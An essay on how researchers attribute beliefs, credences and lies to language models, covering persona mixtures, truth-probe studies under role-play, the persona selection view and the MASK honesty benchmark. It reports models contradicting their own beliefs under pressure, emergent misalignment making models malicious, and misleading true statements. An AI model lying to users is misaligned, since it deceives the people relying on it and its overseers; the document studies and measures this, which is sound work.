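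To separate the model's beliefs from a persona's, a researcher can ask two equivalent questions in one conversation, such as "Is the patient ill?" and "Does the patient have the disease?"

| Source of the answers | Both "yes" | Conflict | Both "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unsure persona, independent answers, one conversation | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| Two certain personas, one conversation | 70% | 0% | 30% |
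| Either, with each question in its own conversation | 49% | 42% | 9% |

The last row shows why separate conversations can't distinguish the certain personas from the unsure one. Each conversation selects a persona afresh, so both answers are "yes" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of pairs in either case. Asking for a probability instead might help, since the unsure persona should state about 0.7 and the certain ones 0 or 1, but this assumes that each persona reports its credence accurately.

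Most mixtures would fall between these extremes. If m is the average rate of "yes" and v is the variance of that rate across personas, then

conflict rate = 2 · [m(1 − m) − v]

For example, if half the weight is on a persona that says "yes" 90 per cent of the time and half on one that says it 50 per cent of the time, v is 0.04 and the answers conflict in 34 per cent of pairs. The researcher can calculate v from the conflict rate but can learn nothing else about the mixture from two questions, just as short records of coin tosses couldn't distinguish two priors with the same first few averages.

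One of the questions should also be reversed, for instance to "Is the patient free of the disease?" Otherwise, a mixture of one persona that always answers yes and another that always answers no would look like two firm opinions about the patient.

### The first answer stays in the text

A more serious flaw in the test is that the network's first answer is part of the context when it answers the second question. A network with one unsure persona and a strong tendency to stay consistent with its first answer would produce 70 per cent "yes" pairs and no conflicts, just as the personas that are certain of their answers would.

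A single persona with a weaker habit of repeating its answers can imitate a mixture whose personas differ less. In the mixture with rates of 90 and 50 per cent, a first "yes" raises the weight of the more affirmative persona from 0.50 to 0.64, so the chance of a second "yes" is 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 76 per cent. A single persona with a rate of 70 per cent that repeats its first answer 19 per cent of the time and otherwise answers afresh has the same chance of giving a second "yes". Both have a conflict rate of 34 per cent.

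The researcher can't remove this influence without losing the test, because an ordinary language model keeps no hidden choice of persona apart from the text of the conversation. Its internal state depends on its weights and the conversation so far. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that when a conversation moves to another server, the same model usually rebuilds that state by reprocessing the transcript, with only tiny numerical differences. So neither persona is fixed before the first answer, and sampling the word "yes" makes one of them more probable.

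A better test would be to ask about something else on which the personas differ. If the affirmative persona is also more likely to recommend a biopsy, a first "yes" should raise the rate of biopsy recommendations by a predictable amount. A habit of repeating answers would not have this effect, but a single persona might also recommend biopsies for patients it has just called ill. The follow-up question should therefore be about something that depends on the persona but not on the patient.

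### Branching after shared reasoning

Smolin and Wilder keep one answer from influencing the next by branching the conversation. For each of 30 cases in each of three domains, they had a model write five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the event was, without asking it to give a number. They then copied each piece five times and asked for a probability from every copy, which gave 750 answers per model and domain. Answers in the same branch share their reasoning, but the model produces each one without the others in its context.

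They did this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and found that the choice of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variance in the answers to one case. If the stated probabilities for a patient have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an even split means a standard deviation of about 7 points between branches and about 7 points within a branch.

In a further experiment they sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all 16 of their questions after each. Answers given after one piece of reasoning helped predict answers given after another, which suggests that copies of a model share much of what they believe about a case. Predictions were generally better between answers that followed the same piece of reasoning, sometimes by a lot.

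"The model's credence" in a patient's illness can therefore be ambiguous even when the prompt and the weights are fixed. If three branches settle near 0.9 and two near 0.4, the average is 0.7, though no branch gives that answer. But the branches need not be different personas. The same doctor might focus on the patient's age in one branch and on the normal blood pressure in another, and reach different conclusions. The reasoning might also contain a phrase such as "fairly likely", which the later answers merely turn into a number. To test for personas, a researcher could branch after text that establishes a character and doesn't mention the patient.

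### Who would hold the belief

The simulator view most strongly denies that there is one believer. On this view, a language model can generate many characters, and the beliefs in its text belong to them. The pseudonymous writer janus set out the view in 2022, and Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds developed a related account of role-play in 2023, which they illustrate with the game of twenty questions. A model may reply that it has thought of an object, then name one object at the end of the game and a different one if the user regenerates the final reply. Both objects fit its earlier answers, so the model need not have chosen either one beforehand.

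*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a network's activations may represent the beliefs of a particular agent even if the network has no consistent beliefs of its own. The documents it learned from contradict each other, so to predict them all well, it has to infer what each author believes and wants. Networks can also distinguish an agent's belief from reality within a single prompt. In *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), models read that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red, and answered "blue" when asked about Anna's belief and "red" when asked about the cup's actual color.

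Both accounts fit base models best. An assistant is different because its developers have trained it to play one character most of the time. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic argue that models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a user who talks to an AI assistant is dealing with something like a character in a story. Anthropic's short summary, also titled *The persona selection model*, gives the example of its model Claude telling employees that it would deliver snacks in person and describing the clothes it would wear. This is hard to interpret as a mistaken belief about its own body. A network that had slipped into predicting a human office worker would produce the same message.

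The persona selection model adds a third explanation for the earlier example in which fine-tuning raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.5. The base model might have given a weight of 0.2 to personas that say "yes" and 0.8 to personas that say "no". Fine-tuning might then have made the two weights equal without changing any persona's opinion or preferences.

Philosophers disagree about which entity, if any, has the beliefs that a network's outputs seem to express. The answer matters in practice for an observer model because it determines which outputs a single credence should explain.

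| Proposed believer | Outputs that its credence should explain |
|---|---|
| Model | Every conversation with the same weights |
| Virtual instance | One conversation, while the same model runs it |
| Thread | One conversation, even if another model takes over |
| Instance-persona | The part of one conversation in which one persona is active |
| Model-persona | Every stretch of any conversation in which the model adopts that persona |

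Few of the philosophers defend the first option. As Beckmann and Butlin report, Goldstein and Lederman (2025) start from the interpretationist view, which ties beliefs to predictability. The same weights behave too differently across conversations for one set of beliefs to predict them all, so Goldstein and Lederman attribute beliefs to instances. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes our conversation partners as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs, and ties these quasi-agents to threads. On this view, a user can be talking to a single partner throughout a conversation even if the company switches models halfway through.

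Beckmann and Butlin object that the new model can't take over the old one's internal state. It has to build its own from the transcript, and the same words may lead it to different plans and expectations. They therefore prefer the virtual instance to the thread, but they introduce the two persona views as serious rivals. Their main reason is coherence, since a long conversation can turn a helpful assistant into a character that claims to be conscious and has different beliefs and values. A forecast based on the assistant's beliefs would then fail. A difficulty for these views is that the new character starts with access to everything the old one had worked out in the conversation, which is odd if they are two minds.

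In the 70 per cent example, the model-persona view would say that one persona has a credence of 1 and the other a credence of 0, while pooling all the conversations would give a single credence of 0.7. The model-persona view predicts behaviour better here. If the researcher offers a bet that is worth taking at any credence above 0.6, an agent with a credence of 0.7 should always accept, but the network would accept only 70 per cent of the time.

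There is also a dispute about whether characters have beliefs at all. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that characters are an illusion in the user's mind, because too little connects one step of a conversation to the next. Keeling and Street (2026) respond to him in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, and Beckmann and Butlin answer that a model carries forward far more than the words. By their count, Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions when it predicts the 101st token. *Fictionalism about Personas* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that personas are fictional characters that the model generates, but that folk psychology is still a good way to predict them. Dung and Thormann (2026) point out that researchers use "roleplay" in several, possibly contradictory, ways, so two people who both call an answer roleplay may disagree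 about whether the model believes it.

### Does the truth signal follow the character?

If a persona is only a way of talking, changing it should change a network's answers but not its internal estimates of truth. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with 15 historical personas, ten real people such as Darwin and five typical figures of an era. For each persona, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, and 120 false statements on matching topics that the character would have rejected.

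The researchers brought out the personas through instructions, biographical examples in the prompt, ordinary fine-tuning on in-character answers, or a more intensive method called Open Character Training. This last method also trains the model on the character's descriptions of itself. For comparison, the researchers included models with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations.

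They measured internal change with truth probes, on a scale where 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. They also presented each false claim as the model's own earlier statement, replied that many experts disagree, and recorded how often the model still asserted the claim. They then asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

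| Training | Rise in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model identified itself as the character 98 per cent of the time, and it always did so when given instructions alone. Yet ordinary fine-tuning barely changed the probe's readings, and the model usually gave up the character's claims when challenged. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that this kind of role-play is shallow and that emergent misalignment is deeper.

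The first conclusion is better supported than the second. The probe scores for emergent misalignment come from statements about historical atrocities and the people responsible, while the behavioural scores come from 13 categories of statement that don't include the historical characters' beliefs, so some of the difference between the rows could come from the statements used. Temperament also affects whether a character stands by a claim, since a stubborn character would defend a claim it half believed and an agreeable one might drop a claim it was sure of.

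The probe's scores also need careful interpretation. After ordinary fine-tuning, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43. Training had raised them by 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 before the model had learned to play any character, which is already well above the average false statement. The probe may respond partly to how plausible or familiar a statement is, and Sturgeon and colleagues accept that it might track something like this instead of belief. The personas still had some effect on the scores. Relative to the model without a persona, the probe scored the falsehoods that the character believed more favourably than the ones the character rejected, for all 15 personas and under both instructions and ordinary fine-tuning.

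Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with each possible answer filled in, and trained a probe to separate factual answers from false ones. For each question, they subtracted the probe's log-odds for the false answer from its log-odds for the factual one, then added up the differences. A negative total means the probe scores the false answers higher overall.

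They first warned that such probes can mislead. When they told the model it was "opposite day" and it should give the opposite of every real answer, the total turned negative even for basic science questions. The probe had apparently learned which answer the model was supposed to give. They then retrained it on opposite-day examples as well, to find a direction that followed the facts under both instructions.

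The new probe's ratings still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. By the end, the probe rated the false answers to questions on those topics as factual, while its readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same. Lampinen and colleagues had replayed these conversations from scripts the model hadn't written, but a conversation that the model did take part in had a similar effect. A science-fiction story that the prompt clearly presented as a story had much less effect.

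They suggest that the model takes on a role that the conversation implies, and its representations change to match. If so, the probe measures how probable a claim is according to the current persona. The model may instead treat the conversation as evidence. Several turns in which both sides accept that chakras have power might raise its credence in that claim, as testimony would, without changing its persona. The weak effect of the story fits both explanations, because a story gives the model less reason to adopt a role or believe a claim.

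The two studies are hard to reconcile, since the historical characters' beliefs were also on the topic of the role but hardly moved. One difference is that Sturgeon and colleagues placed each statement in the user's turn, whereas Lampinen and colleagues read the answer in the model's turn. In a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, Beckmann and Butlin held the model close to its assistant persona while it wrote its replies, and found that its activations during the user's turns hardly changed. A probe in the user's turn might therefore miss the persona. But Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results didn't change significantly when they put the statements in the model's own turn, so the studies probably disagree for another reason, perhaps the choice of topics or the gradual build-up of a conversation.

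Preferences may also depend on the persona. Beckmann and Butlin cite Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction in the activations that tracks how much a model likes a task. When the task was writing a phishing email, this direction was weakly active for the ordinary assistant and strongly active for a malicious persona. A researcher who asks for probabilities in one conversation and decisions in another could therefore be combining one persona's credences with another's utilities, and the fitted losses would then describe neither persona.

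A second experiment by Beckmann and Butlin changed the model's persona without changing the transcript. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to present itself as a conscious being, and edited only the activations stored from its earlier replies, moving them towards the assistant persona. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten without the edit, and a language model ten times out of ten with it. On 12 other questions, the edit lowered the model's average score for the conscious character from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

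This was a preliminary test on one conversation, but the same edit could improve the two-question test. The researcher would leave the first "yes" in the transcript, move the stored activations towards the persona that says "no", and ask the second question. The answer should change if the persona determines it, and stay the same if the network is repeating the "yes" in the transcript. The edit would have to preserve the network's other information about the patient, which the researcher could check by asking the network to recall the test results.

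## What this means for saying that a model believes, lies or is overconfident

Evaluators often say that a model is overconfident, that it orders too many medical tests because it overestimates the risk, or that it is lying. Each claim attributes the model's behavior to a particular ingredient of an observer model. A model is overconfident only if its credences are too extreme, not if its training merely rewarded sounding sure. It overestimates the risk only if its credence that the patient is ill is too high, not if it just gives heavy weight to avoiding missed cases. It lies only if it believes something different from what it says.

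### Overconfidence and unnecessary tests

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, says each time that it is 95 per cent sure, and gets 750 of them right. Its stated probabilities are too high, but its credences may still be accurate. If graders preferred confident answers during fine-tuning, the model could have learned to say "95 per cent" when its credence was 0.75.

A penalty for errors can help separate the two explanations. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and a blank earns nothing, answering raises the expected score only at a credence above 0.8. A model that follows this scoring and leaves the questions blank is not acting on a credence of 0.95, but one that answers them might be acting on that credence or might have ignored the penalty.

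The trade-off from the screening example applies to the claim about tests. Suppose a guideline recommends testing patients whose risk is at least 10 per cent, and a network starts ordering tests at a true risk of 5 per cent. The odds of disease are 1 to 9 at the guideline's threshold and 1 to 19 at the network's, a difference of a factor of about 2.1. The network may be overestimating the odds by that factor, or it may have the odds right and treat a missed case as 2.1 times as bad as the guideline does. It could also be doing some of both.

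Developers need to know whether overconfidence or the loss function explains a model's behavior, because the remedies differ. Yamin and colleagues give the example of a medical agent that fails to ask patients follow-up questions, either because it is overconfident about the diagnosis or because it assigns a loss to burdening the user. Suppose a wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1 and one question would reveal the correct diagnosis. An overconfident agent with a credence of 0.95 in its diagnosis and a loss of 0.1 for asking doesn't ask, because the question would remove an expected loss of only 0.05. An agent with a credence of 0.8 and a loss of 0.3 for asking doesn't ask either, because the question would remove an expected loss of only 0.2. Lowering the overconfident agent's credence to 0.8 would make it ask. The other agent already has that credence and will ask only if its developers reduce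 its loss for asking to below 0.2.

### How MASK identifies a lie

Showing that a model lied requires a measure of its belief that doesn't depend on the suspect statement. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures belief by asking the model about the same fact in prompts that give it no reason to lie. Many earlier "honesty" tests in effect measured accuracy, so more accurate models looked more honest. MASK measures honesty by comparing the model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing its belief with the truth.

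Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. A pressure prompt describes a situation in which a false answer would serve some other goal. Ren and colleagues also ask about the proposition three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the unpressured answers agree, Ren and colleagues treat them as the model's belief; otherwise they record that the model has "no belief" about the proposition. A second language model reads every response and records which version of the proposition the response asserts. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their final verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4 per cent of the time.

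A response counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief. Among ten leading models from 2024 and early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5 per cent. Developers have since replaced these models, so the rates are out of date. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

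The honesty score is 100 per cent minus the share of lies, so evasive answers and cases where the model has no consistent belief count towards it. No model in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded the question or lacked a consistent belief in at least 27 per cent.

This scoring may also explain part of the negative correlation between honesty and computing power. Larger models give consistent answers more often, so they have more beliefs to contradict. A small model might have a consistent belief in 50 per cent of cases and a large one in 90 per cent. If each contradicts half of its beliefs, the small model's lying rate will be 25 per cent and the large model's 45 per cent, even though they are equally honest.

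Random variation is a smaller worry. Suppose pressure has no effect and a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no proposition with probability m every time. The chance that five unpressured answers agree and the pressured one contradicts them is

m⁵(1 − m) + (1 − m)⁵m

which is never more than about 7 per cent. Unless the judge makes many mistakes, most of the contradictions in MASK must come from the pressure prompts.

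### Whether pressure changes the belief

Calling a contradiction a lie assumes that pressure changed what the model said but not what it believes. Ren and colleagues therefore tried to avoid prompts that would change the belief. They excluded prompts that claim "new evidence" for the falsehood, since these might persuade the model. They also excluded obvious fiction and questions of opinion. Where possible, they set the scenarios in years that the training data covers, so that a model couldn't reasonably infer that the facts had changed.

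Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in a proposition when nothing is at stake, and its employer falsely denies the proposition. If making a true statement is worth 1 to the model and supporting its employer's denial is worth g, asserting the proposition has an expected value of 0.9 and denying it has an expected value of 0.1 + g. The model will therefore deny the proposition if g is above 0.8, and that would be a lie. But a model with g = 0 would also assert the proposition when nothing is at stake and deny it when the prompt introduces the employer's position, if that prompt lowered its credence from 0.9 to below 0.5. This would require the model to treat the prompt as more than nine times as probable if the proposition is false as if it is true. The prompt might also bring out a persona with a different credence.

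After each of GPT-4o's pressured responses, Ren and colleagues asked a follow-up question designed to remove the pressure, for instance by taking the model out of its role, and recorded whether it admitted to having lied. Its answers agreed with MASK's verdicts 83.6 per cent of the time, excluding evasive responses. The pressure prompt was still in the context, so if it had acted as evidence for the falsehood, the model should have kept defending the falsehood. The check is much weaker against the persona explanation, because the follow-up question may have removed the persona along with the pressure. It also can't show what the model believed when it made the statement, since a model that reread an honest mistake and noticed the error might give the same answer.

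Evidence on personas gives MASK's assumption some support. Truth-probe readings changed little when Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned a model on historical characters' answers, though they changed much more in the long conversations that Lampinen and colleagues studied. MASK's scenarios are mostly short, so the assumption is more plausible for them than for an assistant that has worked under one set of instructions for hours.

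A better test would keep the pressure prompt in place and add a question about the same fact that the model has no apparent reason to answer falsely. If the scenario asks for a press statement about a product's safety record, the researcher could also ask for the safety figure to enter in a confidential insurance form. A model that has been persuaded, or is playing a character who believes the false figure, should give that figure in both places. A lying model should give it only to the press, unless it also has a reason to deceive the insurer.

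Even if the belief stays fixed, the share of lies depends on how strongly the model holds it as well as on how much the model values honesty. MASK records which answer the model believes but not how strongly. With a credence of c in the truth, the model in the example lies when g, the falsehood's worth to it, is greater than 2c − 1. That threshold is 0.8 if c is 0.9, but only 0.2 if c is 0.6. Two models that value honesty equally can therefore lie at different rates because one is less sure of the facts.

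Ren and colleagues fitted utilities to each model's preferences between described outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet or falsifying a financial report, and found that models which preferred the honest outcomes more strongly tended to lie less. The correlation was about −0.52 with examples that lacked a consistent belief included, and stronger without them. This fits their suggestion that lying can be a form of utility maximisation, but a difference in fine-tuning could have produced both the preferences and the honest answers.

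To lie, a speaker must also intend someone to accept the statement as true. Ren and colleagues say they built this intention into the scenarios and did not check for it separately. In some scenarios, the model drafts a statement for a user who knows it is false and wants to mislead others. The model is then more like a ghostwriter, and it is debatable whether a ghostwriter lies.

Evaluators also infer beliefs differently across the benchmark's categories. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains in its summary of MASK that one category gives the model the relevant facts privately in its instructions and includes no unpressured questions. For those examples, the evaluator has to assume that the model believed its instructions.

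*Did you lie?* (Cooney, June 2026) uses models trained to hold hidden beliefs, so it doesn't need to assume that a belief survives pressure. It assumes instead that the models' written reasoning states what they believe. Neither method covers deception through true but misleading statements, which Berger found in some models.

Smolin and Wilder point out that MASK presupposes that models have beliefs a researcher can elicit, and they offer their own results as a foundation for it. Those results support the view that capable models have steady credences when nobody is pressing them to lie. But none of the 16 questions gave a model a reason to misreport its credence, so the results don't show that credences remain steady under pressure.

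### Whether one attribution can be the right one

Suppose two observer models match a network's outputs in every experiment anyone could run but attribute different credences to it. Interpretationists hold that having a belief means being well predicted by the attribution of that belief, so there may be no further fact about which credence is right. Realists hold that a credence is an actual state of the network, so one attribution can be correct even if no output reveals it.

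The best-known form of the interpretationist's problem comes from David Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974). Lewis imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, desires and means. These facts include the workings of his smallest parts, his history, and what he would have done in other circumstances. Lewis's interpreter could therefore examine a network's weights and activations. For Lewis, indeterminacy begins only "where determination by P leaves off", where P is the whole set of physical facts. Two observer models that fit one experiment equally well do not establish indeterminacy in this sense, since testing at a second noise level or querying the base model often breaks the tie.

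Lewis proposes six principles to guide the interpreter. His Rationalization Principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give good reasons for what he does, ideally by making his action the one with the highest expected utility. This principle can't distinguish between the screening observers, because both maximise expected utility. The Principle of Charity sometimes can, because it requires us to attribute the beliefs and desires that we think Karl ought to have, given his evidence and training. If a fifth of the patients in the network's training data had the disease, and most doctors consider a missed case four times as bad as a false alarm, a prior of 0.2 with losses in that ratio is more charitable than a prior of 0.5 with equal losses.

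Charity helps less when the network does something wrong. In the testing guideline example, we have to attribute an error by a factor of 2.1 either to the network's estimate of the odds or to its loss function. The principle of charity is to attribute as little error as possible, which doesn't determine which of the two is wrong. An evaluator who wants to explain a fault always has this problem.

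MASK relies on something like Lewis's Manifestation Principle, which says that a person's beliefs should normally show in what they are disposed to say, unless they have a special reason for deception or secrecy. In MASK, the unpressured questions are meant to reveal the model's belief, and the pressure prompt supplies the special reason. But Lewis took the principle from common sense about people, and he allowed that the person being interpreted might have no beliefs. A network that learned to reproduce human writing may repeat a popular misconception even without pressure, because people often write it.

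Lewis's *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) call his original problem "unduly individualistic" because it concentrates on Karl, the person being interpreted, who is not the only one of his kind. It isn't obvious what a network's kind would be. It could include other conversations with the same weights, other models from the same developer, or the people whose text the network learned from, and each choice could favour a different interpretation.

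Realists also have a problem with theorems like Savage's, which derive an agent's probabilities from its preferences. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we assume the expected-utility framework. For example, we can replace an agent's credences of 0.2 and 0.8 in two states with their squares, 0.04 and 0.64, which don't sum to one. If the agent then weights each loss by the square root of its degree of belief, every decision stays the same.

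A realist can answer that the squares only describe the same credences in other units, as Fahrenheit and Celsius describe the same temperature. Everyone accepts some differences of this kind. Lewis, for example, lets the interpreter choose the zero and unit of desire arbitrarily. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* proposes an account of when two representations are equivalent.

Whether the two screening observers differ in more than their units depends on what it means for a network to accept a stated risk. If both accepted a stated risk of 30 per cent, only one would flag the patient, which is a good reason to think that the choice between them has a right answer. But if the other observer multiplies the stated odds by four, it flags the patient too and the difference disappears.

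Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Rejecting Representationalism* that such theorems cannot tell us what degrees of belief are. A related proposal treats "degree of belief" as a primitive concept, which our best theory of rational belief and decision uses without reducing it to preferences or bets. An agent could then have credences without wanting anything, as a base model might. But a primitive concept comes with no method of measurement. One of the screening observers can be right under this proposal, but it gives researchers no way to find out which. Probes don't either, because the level of their readings depends on the training examples.

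In practice, realists and interpretationists should want the same experiments. If a network uses the same internal estimate of risk when it states a probability, places a bet and orders a test, a realist has found a good candidate for the credence, and an interpretationist has found an attribution that predicts more of the network's behavior. They disagree only about cases where competing attributions fit all the physical evidence equally well, and research on language models is far from having all that evidence.

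### What to report

Both sides can therefore accept a practical rule that a report should either state only what all the observationally equivalent models share or name the assumption that selects one of them. This rule changes the wording of the examples above as follows.

| Everyday claim | What the equivalent models share | Assumption that would justify the claim |
|---|---|---|
| "It is overconfident." | When it says it is 95 per cent sure, it is right 75 per cent of the time. | It acts on the probabilities it states. |
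| "It orders too many tests because it overestimates the risk." | It starts ordering tests at a 5 per cent risk instead of 10. Its errors in the odds and in the relative cost of a missed case multiply to about 2.1. | It has the same costs as the guideline. |
| "It lied." | It asserts one thing consistently without pressure and the opposite under pressure. | The pressure left its credence unchanged, and it intended someone to accept the statement. |

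The middle column can include more than a description of the outputs. For example, the factor of 2.1 comes from the observer models and limits the possible explanations. If a developer learns that the network overestimates the odds by only 20 per cent, they can infer that its loss function accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.75.

What the models have in common also depends on which models the researcher allows. If the costs can vary with every detail of a patient's description, the models no longer all share the factor of 2.1. If the researcher allows only the guideline's costs, it follows that the risk is overestimated, but only because the researcher assumed those costs. A report should therefore state which models the researcher allowed along with the result.

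Sometimes it is enough to say that a model reverses its statements under pressure, without saying that it lies. A company choosing a model to write safety notices can reject one for the reversals alone. To repair the model, the company needs to know whether the reversals are lies. Training that rewards honesty might stop a model from saying what it believes to be false, but it won't help much if the pressure prompt has led the model to believe the falsehood.
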